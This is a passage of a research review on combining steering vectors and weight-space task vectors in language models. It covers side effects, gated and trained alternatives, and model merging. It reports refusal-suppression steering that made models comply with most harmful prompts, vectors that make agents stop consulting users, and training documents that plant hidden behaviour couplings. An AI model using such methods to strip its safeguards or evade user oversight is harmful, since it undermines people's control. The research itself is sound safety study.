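| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Honesty and factuality | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Commonsense morality | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reasoning barely changed, so a developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed nearly all the side effects. Some individual changes were much larger than the averages, with the worst declines reaching 76% for a social behaviour and 26% for commonsense morality.

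Some of the smaller values may be noise. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, so a single changed answer moves its score by 0.9 points. Because the formula squares every change, random gains and losses don't cancel out.

Of 990 measured changes in untargeted behaviours, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were larger on average and made up 84% of the sum of squared changes. But suppressing refusal improved honesty and factuality more than it harmed them.

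The large effects of suppressing refusal may not apply to adding vectors. Three of the five methods add a fixed vector. Of the other two, DIM removes the part of the activations that lies along a difference-in-means vector, and ACE resets that part to a typical baseline level. At the standard settings, DIM and ACE made the models comply with 54% to 80% of harmful validation prompts. With the other three methods, compliance never exceeded 7%. The average of 12.9 points for social behaviours therefore includes many cases where steering hardly worked, and successful suppression probably had larger side effects. But those side effects come mainly from removing a direction, which, unlike adding a fixed vector, changes each activation by a different amount.

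The hallucination results are more relevant to sums, because some of the additive methods worked there. In Llama, CAA and PCA both reduced unsupported factual claims (extrinsic hallucination). PCA also reduced contradictions of the supplied text (intrinsic hallucination), but CAA increased them. CAA uses the difference in means between the contrasting activations, while PCA uses the direction in which they vary most. Two vectors for the same target can therefore have opposite side effects, so a developer has to measure those effects for the specific vector used.

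Side effects also differed between models. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the hallucination experiments, the shifts ranged from 28% left to 25% right. Llama failed to give a valid answer to about two thirds of the political questions, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options. The shifts may therefore not appear in written answers.

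Siu and colleagues' standard settings already exclude the most disruptive interventions by rejecting any combination of layer and coefficient that changes next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

They suggest that side effects may arise because models store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, an idea known as superposition. They didn't test this hypothesis.

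### Nearly orthogonal vectors with a shared effect

Nearly orthogonal vectors can still have many side effects, so overlap between vectors is not the only cause. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, March 2026) found this in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. Yap made vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference.

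Each vector took three steps to make:

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts that call for a lot or a little of the trait. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.
2. Train a linear probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the strengths of those directions.
3. Add up the dictionary directions, weighted by the probe. The result is a steering vector for the residual stream.

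Yap tested each vector on its own in 50 scenarios where the model could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user for help. The table shows each vector's effects at a coefficient of 2, measured by Cohen's d, the difference between the steered and unsteered means divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 usually count as large.

| Vector | Never asked the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that run code or write files |
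|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the model ask the user less often, although the largest cosine similarity between any two was 0.086. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly move the model along one "agency axis", from deferring to the user to acting independently. Even the deference vector reduced asking, possibly because Yap defines deference to include following instructions literally, and a model that does so has less reason to ask questions.

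The evidence for one axis is strongest for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, which clearly increased other tool calls. Yap reports that the persistence and risk vectors suppressed questions to the user without replacing them with other actions. The autonomy measure counts a run with no tool calls as autonomous, so it can't distinguish an independent agent from one that has stopped using its tools.

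The cosines are also hard to interpret, as Yap notes, because most of the vectors come from different layers. Yap considers the comparison between the tool-use and risk vectors the most meaningful, since both are at layer 21. Their cosine was −0.065, yet both reduced asking. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that two vectors have independent effects, although the shared effect here might be a general disruption of tool use. Steering with random vectors of the same length would have tested that explanation, but Yap didn't include any.

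A simple calculation shows how orthogonal vectors can affect the same choice. Suppose that, at the layer where the developer adds the vectors, the direction g most increases the model's tendency to act rather than ask. Later layers convert movement along g into that choice. For small pushes, the effect of a vector depends on its cosine with g, not on its cosine with another steering vector. If a and b are orthogonal, the only restriction is

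cos²(a, g) + cos²(b, g) ≤ 1.

Both can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with g. Even five mutually orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.45 with g, about 20 times the typical value for a random direction in this model's 2,048 dimensions.

The vectors could also change behaviour through different features in the later layers. One might weaken features that lead to a question, while another strengthens features that lead to a web search. Yap describes distinct pushes as converging on the same behaviour but didn't trace how this happens.

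However, the two vectors favoured different tools. The autonomy vector raised the share of tool calls that run code from 0% to 48%. With the tool-use vector at a coefficient of 3, 88% of all calls were web searches. Adding the two might combine these preferences, but it would also shift the choice between asking and acting twice, once with each vector. Yap tested only one model and measured behaviour only through tool calls, so it is unclear how common this pattern is.

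### Side effects learned from documents

Side effects can also come from associations that the model learned in training. In *Behavioral Couplings* (October 2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues deliberately created such associations by training Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on documents about fictitious characters who each have two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The training set for each character combined 1,000 of these documents with about the same amount of ordinary web text.

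After this stage, the models showed neither behaviour. Hahm and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours, such as science explained in the style of a rubber duck. The other behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it, depending on the model and character. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning never produced the other behaviour.

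The association was fairly specific. After fine-tuning on similar behaviours that the documents didn't mention, such as a preference for cats instead of owls, Qwen showed the other behaviour in at most 10% of its answers.

The side effect could also occur in only one direction. Training Qwen to discourage friendships did not make it talk like a rubber duck, though for the other two characters the effect occurred in both directions. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the plain style of the training answers may have counteracted the rubber-duck style. The cosine between two vectors can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same whichever vector comes first.

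They then replaced the second round of training with steering. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector from the model's answers under prompts for and against that behaviour. They added the vector for one behaviour to the document-trained Qwen model and measured the rate of the other. To test whether overlap between the two vectors caused the side effect, they repeated this after orthogonalizing the first vector against the second. The table gives the highest rate of the other behaviour, in percent, over all the layers and coefficients tested.

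| Steered behaviour | Other behaviour | Original vector | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60 | 70 |
| Interest in quantum research | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90 | 80 |
| Rubber-duck style | Discouraging friendships | 70 | 60 |

Removing the overlap made almost no difference. Each rate comes from ten answers, so each change in the table amounts to one answer. The rates overstate what a typical setting would do, because they are the best results from a large search and the side effect appeared only in limited ranges of layers and coefficients. But they are unlikely to be false positives, because the same search in Qwen without the document training never produced the other behaviour.

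After orthogonalization, the projected vector could still produce the intended behaviour in every answer, but the side effect remained. This is probably because the model's later layers had learned to connect the two behaviours. When the vector pushes the model toward the intended behaviour, these layers can produce the other one even if the vector no longer overlaps with that behaviour's own vector. Hahm and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism, and a single vector may also miss part of how the model represents the other behaviour.

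Associations could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents that linked discouraging friendships to a third behaviour, recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. Although no document linked whisky to the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers after fine-tuning on that style alone. They call this "composition", but they combined sets of training documents, not steering vectors.

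The study does include another kind of combination, in which it adds a steering vector to a model whose weights the document training had already changed. Neither change alone produced the other behaviour, but together they did. If rates of behaviour were additive, the combined rate would have been zero.

This doesn't prove that the effects interact inside the model, because they may simply add up, with the behaviour appearing only when their sum passes a threshold. Hahm and colleagues also extracted a new steering vector from each model, so the vectors used with and without the document training differed slightly.

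### Predicting the side effects of a sum

If side effects are additive, a developer can predict them by adding the changes each vector causes alone. The Careless score in *PERSONA* followed this rule, although one of the two vectors barely changed it. Additivity also lets the developer offset unwanted changes. For example, if a conciseness vector lowers warmth by 6 points and a warmth vector raises it by 12, adding the warmth vector at half strength should cancel the loss. This also assumes that the warmth vector's effect is proportional to its coefficient, and the developer still has to account for that vector's side effects.

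Adding a second vector to offset a side effect can be impractical even when the effects are additive. In the experiment by Ogasawara and colleagues, subtracting a sycophancy vector lowered warmth by 35 points, while adding the warmth vector raised it by only 4.5. Cancelling the loss would take nearly eight times as much of the warmth vector, assuming its effect kept growing in proportion. Steering that strongly could well ruin the text before the warmth was restored.

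Yap's results show that this assumption can be unreliable. Without steering, 38% of runs had no tool calls. With the tool-use vector, that share rose to 58% at a coefficient of 2 but fell to 26% at 3. A developer should therefore test each vector at the coefficient planned for the sum. Tests of single vectors can still miss a behaviour that appears only when two changes combine to cross a threshold, as may have happened in the study by Hahm and colleagues.

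When side effects are not additive, every combination needs its own test. Five vectors with fixed coefficients have 26 combinations of two or more, and ten vectors have 1,013. Siu and colleagues estimate that one full run of their benchmark, including extracting the vector, takes one to three hours on a single GPU. Testing one final combination is therefore practical, but testing all 1,013 would take roughly 1,000 to 3,000 GPU hours. Letting users choose the coefficients would multiply the number of cases.

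Even a full test covers only the behaviours that someone thought to measure. For example, a standard safety benchmark would probably not check what a model that talks like a rubber duck recommends as a birthday present for a classmate.

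## Trained and nonlinear alternatives to the plain sum

Because plain sums are unreliable, several groups have built methods to replace them. Some of these methods let each vector's strength depend on the text, some fit the vectors or their strengths jointly, and some don't add vectors at all. When a method does better than the plain sum, its design suggests what the sum lacked, but only if the sum's layers and coefficients were well chosen.

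### Gates that read each token

A plain sum pushes equally hard at every token, even where the text already shows the intended behaviour. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, tried to avoid this with a method called MAT-Steer, which gives each steering vector θₜ a gate. The gate reads the activation a at one token and returns a number between 0 and 1:

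Gₜ(a) = σ(wₜ · a + bₜ),

where σ is the logistic function. The steered activation is a + G₁(a)θ₁ + G₂(a)θ₂ and so on, rescaled to the original length of a. Training fits the gates and the vectors together, with four aims:

- The steered activations of bad examples should resemble the activations of good ones.
- Gates should stay near zero on activations that are already good.
- On the rest, only a few gates should open.
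- The vectors should be orthogonal to one another.

Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward truthful, non-toxic and unbiased answers at once, and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test for each goal. ITI is an earlier method that applies the same steering vector to every token, and LITO is a stronger method from the same family.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
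| Unsteered | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
| ITI | 52.7 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| LITO | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

MAT-Steer scores 5 to 9 points higher than ITI, but this comparison doesn't include a plain sum of MAT-Steer's own vectors, so the lead could come from better vectors as well as from the gates. Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time and found that each contributed, and that the limit on open gates contributed most.

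Each of these tests measures one attribute on its own set of questions. A gate can therefore do well by opening only for the relevant questions, much as a task vector in a disentangled image classifier affects only its own images. Free writing is a harder test because every quality applies to every answer. In that test, GPT-4 rated answers on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. MAT-Steer had the higher average rating in 72% of comparisons against ITI, 68% against putting examples in the prompt, and 56% against LITO.

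### Gates trained for each combination

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, from October 2026, reports an attempt to reproduce MAT-Steer in which the second attribute often had little effect. The researchers say that this doesn't show MAT-Steer to be ineffective. Their own method keeps ordinary difference-in-means vectors and trains only the gates:

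1. At every layer, compute a vector for each attribute and scale it to length 1.
2. For each attribute and layer, train a gate α = w · h + b, which sets the vector's coefficient from the current residual stream h. Training uses 60 example answers that show the attribute and adjusts the gate until the steered model predicts them well.
3. To combine attributes, start from these gates and train them again with all the vectors active, so that each gate reads a stream that the other vectors have already changed.
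4. During generation, add the vectors at every layer and token with the coefficients that the gates return.

The model still receives a weighted sum at each layer, but the weights now depend on the text, the layer and the other vectors. Unlike MAT-Steer's gates, these weights can also be negative.

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They paired each of nine languages with each of 14 behavioural directions, such as humorous, serious, formal and toxic, which made 126 pairs. The score is the harmonic mean of success on each attribute and, in most cases, the relevance of the answer. The table gives averages over all models and pairs, in percent.

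| Method | Score on pairs |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first fixed | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Plain sum | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

When the researchers combined three attributes, the jointly trained gates scored at least 80% in every model.

The scores for single attributes help show how much of the improvement came from better individual vectors and how much from a smaller loss when combining them. Used alone with constant coefficients, the vectors averaged 82% for languages and 70% for behaviours, and gates raised these averages to 93% and 78%. If the pairs had kept these separate scores, they would have averaged roughly 70% with constant coefficients and 80% with gates. Combining therefore lowered the average by about 20 points for the plain sum and about 15 for the separately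 trained gates.

Using a gate to set each vector's strength based on the input made each vector work better but removed little of the loss from combining them. Training the gates together removed nearly all of that loss. Extra training is an unlikely explanation, because training single gates for longer didn't help.

The lead over prompting depends heavily on two attributes that safety-trained models resist when asked: complying with harmful requests and writing toxic text. When each was tested alone, prompting scored 8% and 15%, while gates scored 91% and 61%. Over the other 21 single attributes, prompting averaged 87% and gates 85%.

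Combinations of three in Aya-Expanse-8B show a similar pattern. For formal answers that comply with harmful requests, the gates scored 88% and prompting 59%, averaged over the nine languages. Both scored close to 100% for formal and non-toxic answers, and prompting led by 82% to 79% for humorous and unbiased ones. The gates did better on other combinations, such as formal and truthful answers, where they scored 81% and prompting 70%.

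The researchers trained the gates jointly for each pair of attributes, so these results don't show how the gates handle an unseen combination. They did test the gates on questions in seven languages not used in training, asking for answers in one of the nine trained languages and a given style. The gates scored 0.68, compared with 0.45 for the plain sum and 0.79 for prompting.

### Fitting each vector after the last

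*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (March 2026) describes sequential adaptive steering, which fits the vectors one at a time. It fits the first trait's vector on the unsteered model, applies that vector, and fits the next trait's vector on the shifted activations, so each later vector accounts for the changes that earlier ones make. The method's success rate fell without this sequential fitting.

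The contextual gates provide a more precise estimate of what sequential fitting can achieve. Training only the second gate, with the first active but fixed, raised the average from 64.8% to 78.3%, about three quarters of the gain from training both together. Most of the benefit therefore came from adapting the second attribute to the first.

Fitting vectors one after another can cause problems when users change the coefficients. A third vector fitted with the first two active may no longer suit the model once a user turns off or reverses the first. Fitting the vectors at several strengths might make them more robust, but would require more training.

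### Gradients, rotations and conceptors

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, argue that plain sums fail because behaviours don't combine linearly in activation space. Their method, K-Steering, replaces stored vectors with a classifier:

1. Train a small neural network to recognize, from an activation, which of several tones or debating styles the model is using.
2. While the model writes, compute a loss L that falls as the classifier's scores for the wanted labels rise.
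3. Move the activation a against the gradient of that loss: a′ = a − α∇L(a).

With a linear classifier, the gradient would be the same for every activation, and the method would reduce to adding an average of fixed vectors. With a nonlinear classifier, the direction depends on the activation. However, the loss averages the scores of the wanted labels, so its gradient is the average of their separate gradients, and a single step is still additive across labels for any given activation. Labels can interact only over several steps, and the main experiments used only one step.

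Oozeer and colleagues compared K-Steering with the mean of single steering vectors in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They trained another classifier on final-layer activations and measured how much each method raised that classifier's probabilities for the wanted labels. The table shows their results averaged over five combinations of model and dataset.

| Labels combined | Mean of vectors | K-Steering |
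|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The rows aren't comparable because the classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so three labels can average at most a third. Within rows, K-Steering was ahead in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was Mistral-7B with two labels, where the mean of vectors led by 0.12 to 0.09, although the paper's text describes K-Steering as better there too. K-Steering also had a large lead with a single label, so its advantage can't come only from handling combinations.

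The measure is probably biased towards K-Steering, because K-Steering follows the gradients of a classifier with the same design as the one used for scoring. K-Steering did less well when a judge model read the text. Oozeer and colleagues gave the judge the combinations where the classifier had shown the largest differences, and with three labels the judge chose the mean of vectors in three of five cases. When they applied both methods at every layer, they found no clear winner.

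ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates each activation within a subspace that contains the directions for all the wanted attributes. Rotation preserves the activation's length, no matter how many attributes are added. ORBIT needs no training and sets the steering strength separately for each token.

ORBIT works better for changes of style than its 48.2% in the comparison with contextual gates suggests. It averaged 78% when the target language was English, ahead of prompting at 73% and the plain sum at 71%, but only 22% when the target was Arabic. Rotation therefore did well at changing behaviours but often failed when the model also had to switch language.

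Postmus and Abreu (2024) studied an earlier alternative, conceptors, in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*. A conceptor is a matrix computed from example activations. Multiplying an activation by it keeps the directions in which the examples vary most and shrinks the others. To combine two goals, they used matrix versions of logical operations such as AND, and they report that, on a set of tasks, this worked better than adding steering vectors.

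### Steering tokens

Another option is to combine behaviours in the prompt instead of in the activations. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained artificial tokens that each stand for an instruction. Each token's embedding is the vector that enters the first layer, so the model processes the token like a word.

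Training has two stages:

1. For each behaviour, give one copy of the model a question with a written instruction, such as to answer in Spanish. Give another copy the question followed by the new token. Adjust only the token's embedding until the second copy's output probabilities match the first's.
2. Fix these embeddings and train one connecting token, which stands between two behaviours. The target is now the model's output when it reads both written instructions. An extra penalty keeps the connector's embedding orthogonal to those of the behaviours.

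The study used 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering language, length, letter case and number of sentences. Radevski and colleagues kept four of them out of the connector's training: German, title case, 70 to 90 words and three sentences. These four still had trained tokens, so they test whether the connector works with behaviours it has not joined before. The connector's training also included no combinations of three behaviours.

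An answer counts as a success only if it satisfies every constraint. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates in percent. "Unseen" combinations include at least one of the four behaviours.

| Method | Pairs, seen | Pairs, unseen | Triples, seen | Triples, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Tokens without a connector | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens with the connector | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
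| Tokens, connector and instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |

The unseen pairs are harder in themselves, since written instructions also do worse on them. German with title case, for example, is awkward because German capitalizes all nouns. The connector's success rate fell by 14 points from seen to unseen pairs, compared with 19 for written instructions, so there is no sign that it depends on having been trained on a particular pair.

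Even without a connector, the tokens satisfied both constraints in 62% of unseen pairs. This is likely because a chat model has already learned to follow several instructions in one prompt, and can do the same with tokens that imitate instructions. A vector added at a middle layer skips the earlier part of this processing.

The merged adapters provide evidence about task vectors because both are changes to the weights. Radevski and colleagues trained one adapter per behaviour and merged the adapters with DARE, without training on any combination. On seen pairs, 81.5% of answers satisfied both constraints, so weight changes can combine even when both must affect the same answer. But the rate fell to 17.6% on triples that included one of the four harder behaviours.

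The tokens outperform written instructions mostly in Qwen models. In Llama3-8B, the two were about equal on unseen pairs, at 67.0% and 67.8%, and using both raised the rate to 76.3%. With four behaviours in Qwen3-14B, written instructions reached 64.4%, the tokens 53.5%, and the two together 67.5%. The tokens therefore look more useful as an addition to instructions than as a replacement for them.

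### Whether the summed baselines were fair

Radevski and colleagues also tested a sum of steering vectors, which satisfied both constraints in 0.5% of unseen pairs and all three in 0.1% of unseen triples. They added every vector at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, which they chose by testing behaviours one at a time. Even the few answers that satisfied the constraints averaged 1.1 for quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

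No scores are reported for the single vectors, so the failure may have little to do with addition. If the vectors hardly work alone, their sum can't work either, and a shared coefficient may be too large for some behaviours and too small for others. Adding a constant vector is also badly suited to enforcing a length of 70 to 90 words, because the model has to keep writing at word 40 and stop by word 90. This baseline is therefore very weak evidence against summing vectors for traits such as tone.

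The three studies that tested a sum or mean tuned it in different ways.

| Method under test | Own coefficient for each vector | Layers | Retuned for each combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual gates | Yes | All, with the same coefficient | No |
| K-Steering | No | One, chosen by testing | Yes |
| Steering tokens | No | Layer 10 | No |

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* computed the plain sum with coefficients that were good for single attributes, but the combined steering was probably too strong for pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning was 74.6% without steering, 62.9% with one vector and 32.0% with two. On MMLU, which has four options per question, accuracy with two vectors was 25.1%, about what guessing would give. With the jointly trained gates, average accuracy was 65.6%. Smaller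 coefficients might have prevented much of the damage from the plain sum, so part of its 33.6-point gap with the gates may come from tuning.

The K-Steering study had the best-tuned baseline. For every combination of labels, Oozeer and colleagues searched for the largest coefficient at which a judge model still rated the text coherent. The baseline averaged the vectors instead of summing them, but this didn't dilute them because the coefficient was tuned. All the vectors in a combination shared one coefficient, however. K-Steering beat this baseline only slightly in the judged text. This is consistent with good tuning closing much of the gap, but the studies differ too much in their tasks and measures to establish it.

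None of the three searched for a separate coefficient for each vector within each combination. The contextual gates could provide this baseline with little extra work. With w fixed at zero and only b trained, the gates would return a constant coefficient for each vector and layer, tuned for the combination. Comparing that plain sum with the full gates would show how much of the improvement requires the strength to depend on the text.

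### What the replacements give up

With plain steering vectors, a developer can extract each vector once and use it in any combination. The trained methods are less flexible. MAT-Steer trains its vectors to be orthogonal to one another, so adding an attribute generally requires retraining the whole set. K-Steering has a similar limit because its classifier has a fixed list of labels.

Training the contextual gates jointly takes about four and a half minutes per pair on one A100 GPU. That is a short time for one product, but training all 126 pairs would take almost ten hours per model, not counting the search for good training settings. Steering tokens avoid separate training for each combination, but each new behaviour needs its own token, which Radevski and colleagues trained on 50,000 examples.

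The coefficients also become harder to interpret. In a plain sum, a positive coefficient for German means a push toward German at every token. After joint training in Llama-3.1-8B, the two gates in a combination had the same sign at only 39% of the positions and layers, down from 71%. At most positions, one vector was therefore pushing away from its own attribute. Developers can no longer tell from the coefficients what behaviour to expect, even though the combination works.

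Steering tokens are easier to read in one respect, since the prompt lists the behaviours explicitly. The token for French has an embedding close to that of the word "French". But the tokens have no coefficient for slightly increasing formality or halving humour. Their order also matters, unlike that of vectors added at a single layer. In the test with four behaviours, the success rates of the best and worst orders differed by an average of 60 points, compared with 20 points for written instructions.

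## Writing a behavioural specification as a sum of vectors

A behavioural specification states how a model should behave across situations. Developers normally write it in words. An alternative is a weighted list of concept vectors, such as

1.0 × honesty + 0.5 × warmth − 0.8 × sycophancy,

which the developer adds to the model's activations or weights. The list would be short and easy to read, and changing one line would require no retraining. But a specification has to work on prompts that nobody tried in advance, which is a much stronger demand than getting two traits to appear together in a test.

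### The algebraic value editing conjecture

This idea comes partly from a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. Its training rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right.

In a 2023 blog post, Alex Turner described two steering vectors for this network. Both are differences in activations between two versions of a maze, with the mouse at the starting square:

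- The cheese vector is the activations with the cheese present minus those with it absent. Subtracting it made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese.
- The top-right vector is the activations with a path opened to the top-right corner minus those for the original maze. Adding it often drew the mouse to that corner.

Turner and his collaborators proposed the algebraic value editing conjecture that simple techniques can deeply modify "a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. In their example, a developer runs a language model on prompts that lead it to give nice and not-nice completions, computes a "niceness vector" from the activations, and adds it to the activations in later runs.

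Turner speculated that several vectors can be combined, which is not part of the conjecture. If n vectors combine without interfering with each other, including or omitting each one gives 2ⁿ configurations. If each can be omitted, or added or subtracted either strongly or weakly, there are about 5ⁿ. For ten vectors, the totals are 1,024 and about 9.8 million.

Turner reports that the two maze vectors worked together, with "roughly additive effects". The evidence is a set of pictures showing which way the mouse tends to move from each square, without statistics for the combination. The team did measure the cheese vector alone, and found that subtracting it in 100 mazes lowered the median probability of choosing the path to the cheese at the deciding fork from 0.81 to 0.03.

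The pair is also an easy case, because a mouse that ignores the cheese usually heads toward the top right anyway, so the two changes push it in much the same direction. The team's formal paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), claims only partial control over the network.

### Averaging models trained on different rewards

The weight-space version of the proposal also dates from 2023. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started from one fine-tuned model and trained a separate copy for each of several rewards. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher on a reward function. They then averaged the copies' weights with coefficients λ that sum to 1:

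λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ,

where θ₀ is the shared starting point and each τ is a task vector. The user's preferences determine the coefficients, so one set of trained copies can serve many users.

In one test, LLaMA-7B summarized news articles, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Both rewards apply to every summary, so this tests task vectors on shared inputs, which the image-classification experiments did not. Varying λ from 0 to 1 produced a range of trade-offs close to those of models trained directly on mixtures of the two rewards. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each range and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for direct training. For summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging also needs much less compute, because direct training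 requires a new run for every mixture.

These results support a weaker claim than functional additivity. Rame and colleagues tested whether the averaged model scores at least the weighted average of the separate models' scores on each reward. Suppose one model scores 8 for completeness and 2 for accuracy, and another scores 3 and 7. An equal mixture passes if it scores at least 5.5 and 4.5, so the method can work as intended without producing a model that scores both 8 and 7.

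They also averaged four models for a helpful assistant. The four reward models differed in architecture and training procedure, but all judged whether an answer was adequate, so the result is weak evidence about combining four distinct traits.

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested preferences that differ more. They trained Tulu-7B separately for six preferences in three opposing pairs: elementary or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Choosing one from each pair gives eight combinations, and for each they merged the three matching models. Judges compared the merged models' answers with those from other methods on 50 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the merged models won, ignoring ties.

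| Compared with | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary training on general preferences | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Prompting for the three preferences | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| One model trained on all eight combinations | 53.0 | 43.8 |

Human judges preferred merging to prompting, but joint training to merging. GPT-4 rated merging slightly above joint training, but it had also supplied the training feedback, so the human result is more informative. A method wins a comparison if it beats the other on more of the three preferences than it loses, so merged models could win often while neglecting one preference each time.

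When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, they had to train only two new models for merging, but had to retrain the joint baseline on all 16 combinations. The merged models won 59% of the decided comparisons judged by GPT-4. Merging has the advantage that the number of models to train grows only in proportion to the number of preferences. With ten pairs of opposing preferences, a developer would train 20 models to cover 1,024 combinations.

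### Why the user's weights can be the wrong coefficients

Setting λ equal to the user's preference weights worked well for Rame and colleagues in image captioning with two rewards. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show how it can fail, using a toy model with two weights, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

Training on r₁ alone puts the model at (1, 1), and training on r₂ alone puts it at (3, −1). A user who values the rewards equally would average these points. The table compares that average with alternatives. Xie and colleagues give the points in three of the rows, and the rest of the table follows from their formulas.

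| Method | Point | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the two models | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Best possible average of the same models (0.29 and 0.71) | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Equal average of models trained on mixed rewards | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

The second reward penalizes errors in y four times as heavily as the first, and an equal average of the weights does not account for this. Unequal coefficients help, but no average of the two specialists reaches the optimum.

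In the third row, each model trains on a 60–40 mixture of the rewards instead of a single reward. Xie and colleagues report that this also gives better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups in language models. As with the jointly trained gates, the components combine better when the training of each takes the others into account. However, a component trained on 60% of one goal and 40% of another can no longer be labelled with a single goal.

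Merging can also damage a property that both models share. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) cites a finding that merging two security-aligned models could compromise security.

### Weight vectors for single behaviours

A reward often covers several behaviours, so a vector made from a narrower contrast corresponds more closely to one line of a specification. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, subtract the weights of models trained on contrasting styles and add the difference to a base model at an adjustable strength. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tune one copy of a model toward a behaviour such as sycophancy and another toward its opposite, then subtract the weights and use the difference in the same way.

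Fierro and Roger compared this with steering activations and found that the weight vectors often generalized further beyond the training questions before general ability declined. One plausible reason is that a change to the weights can alter how the model processes each input, while a steering vector adds the same amount to every activation. They also found that a weight vector could partly undo sycophancy that had appeared during fine-tuning on another task, while keeping the gains on that task. This is encouraging for combining a skill with a correction, but a specification with many behaviours would be a much larger test.

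### What each component would have to do

Each vector in the sum has to represent what its label describes, and labels can easily mislead. Subtracting the cheese vector reduced cheese-seeking, but adding it did not increase cheese-seeking, and the vector usually transferred to another maze only if the cheese was in about the same place. This suggests that it represents the presence of cheese in a particular place rather than a desire for cheese. The top-right vector may likewise make the network respond as if a path to the corner were open. In language models, Yap's deference vector made the model ask the user less often, which few people would expect from its name.

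To serve as a specification, a sum of vectors also has to keep its effect on inputs other than those used to build it. The top-right vector had no effect in one small maze, and a version taken from that maze drew the mouse to the centre of a larger maze. In language models, the format of the prompt can change how strongly two task vectors interact.

The components must not change one another's effects. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the Outgoing vector blocked most of the effect of subtracting the Compassionate one. A reader of the list couldn't tell that the sociability line had weakened the compassion line. Even if the effects added exactly, the list could still be incomplete, because each vector can have side effects that its label doesn't describe.

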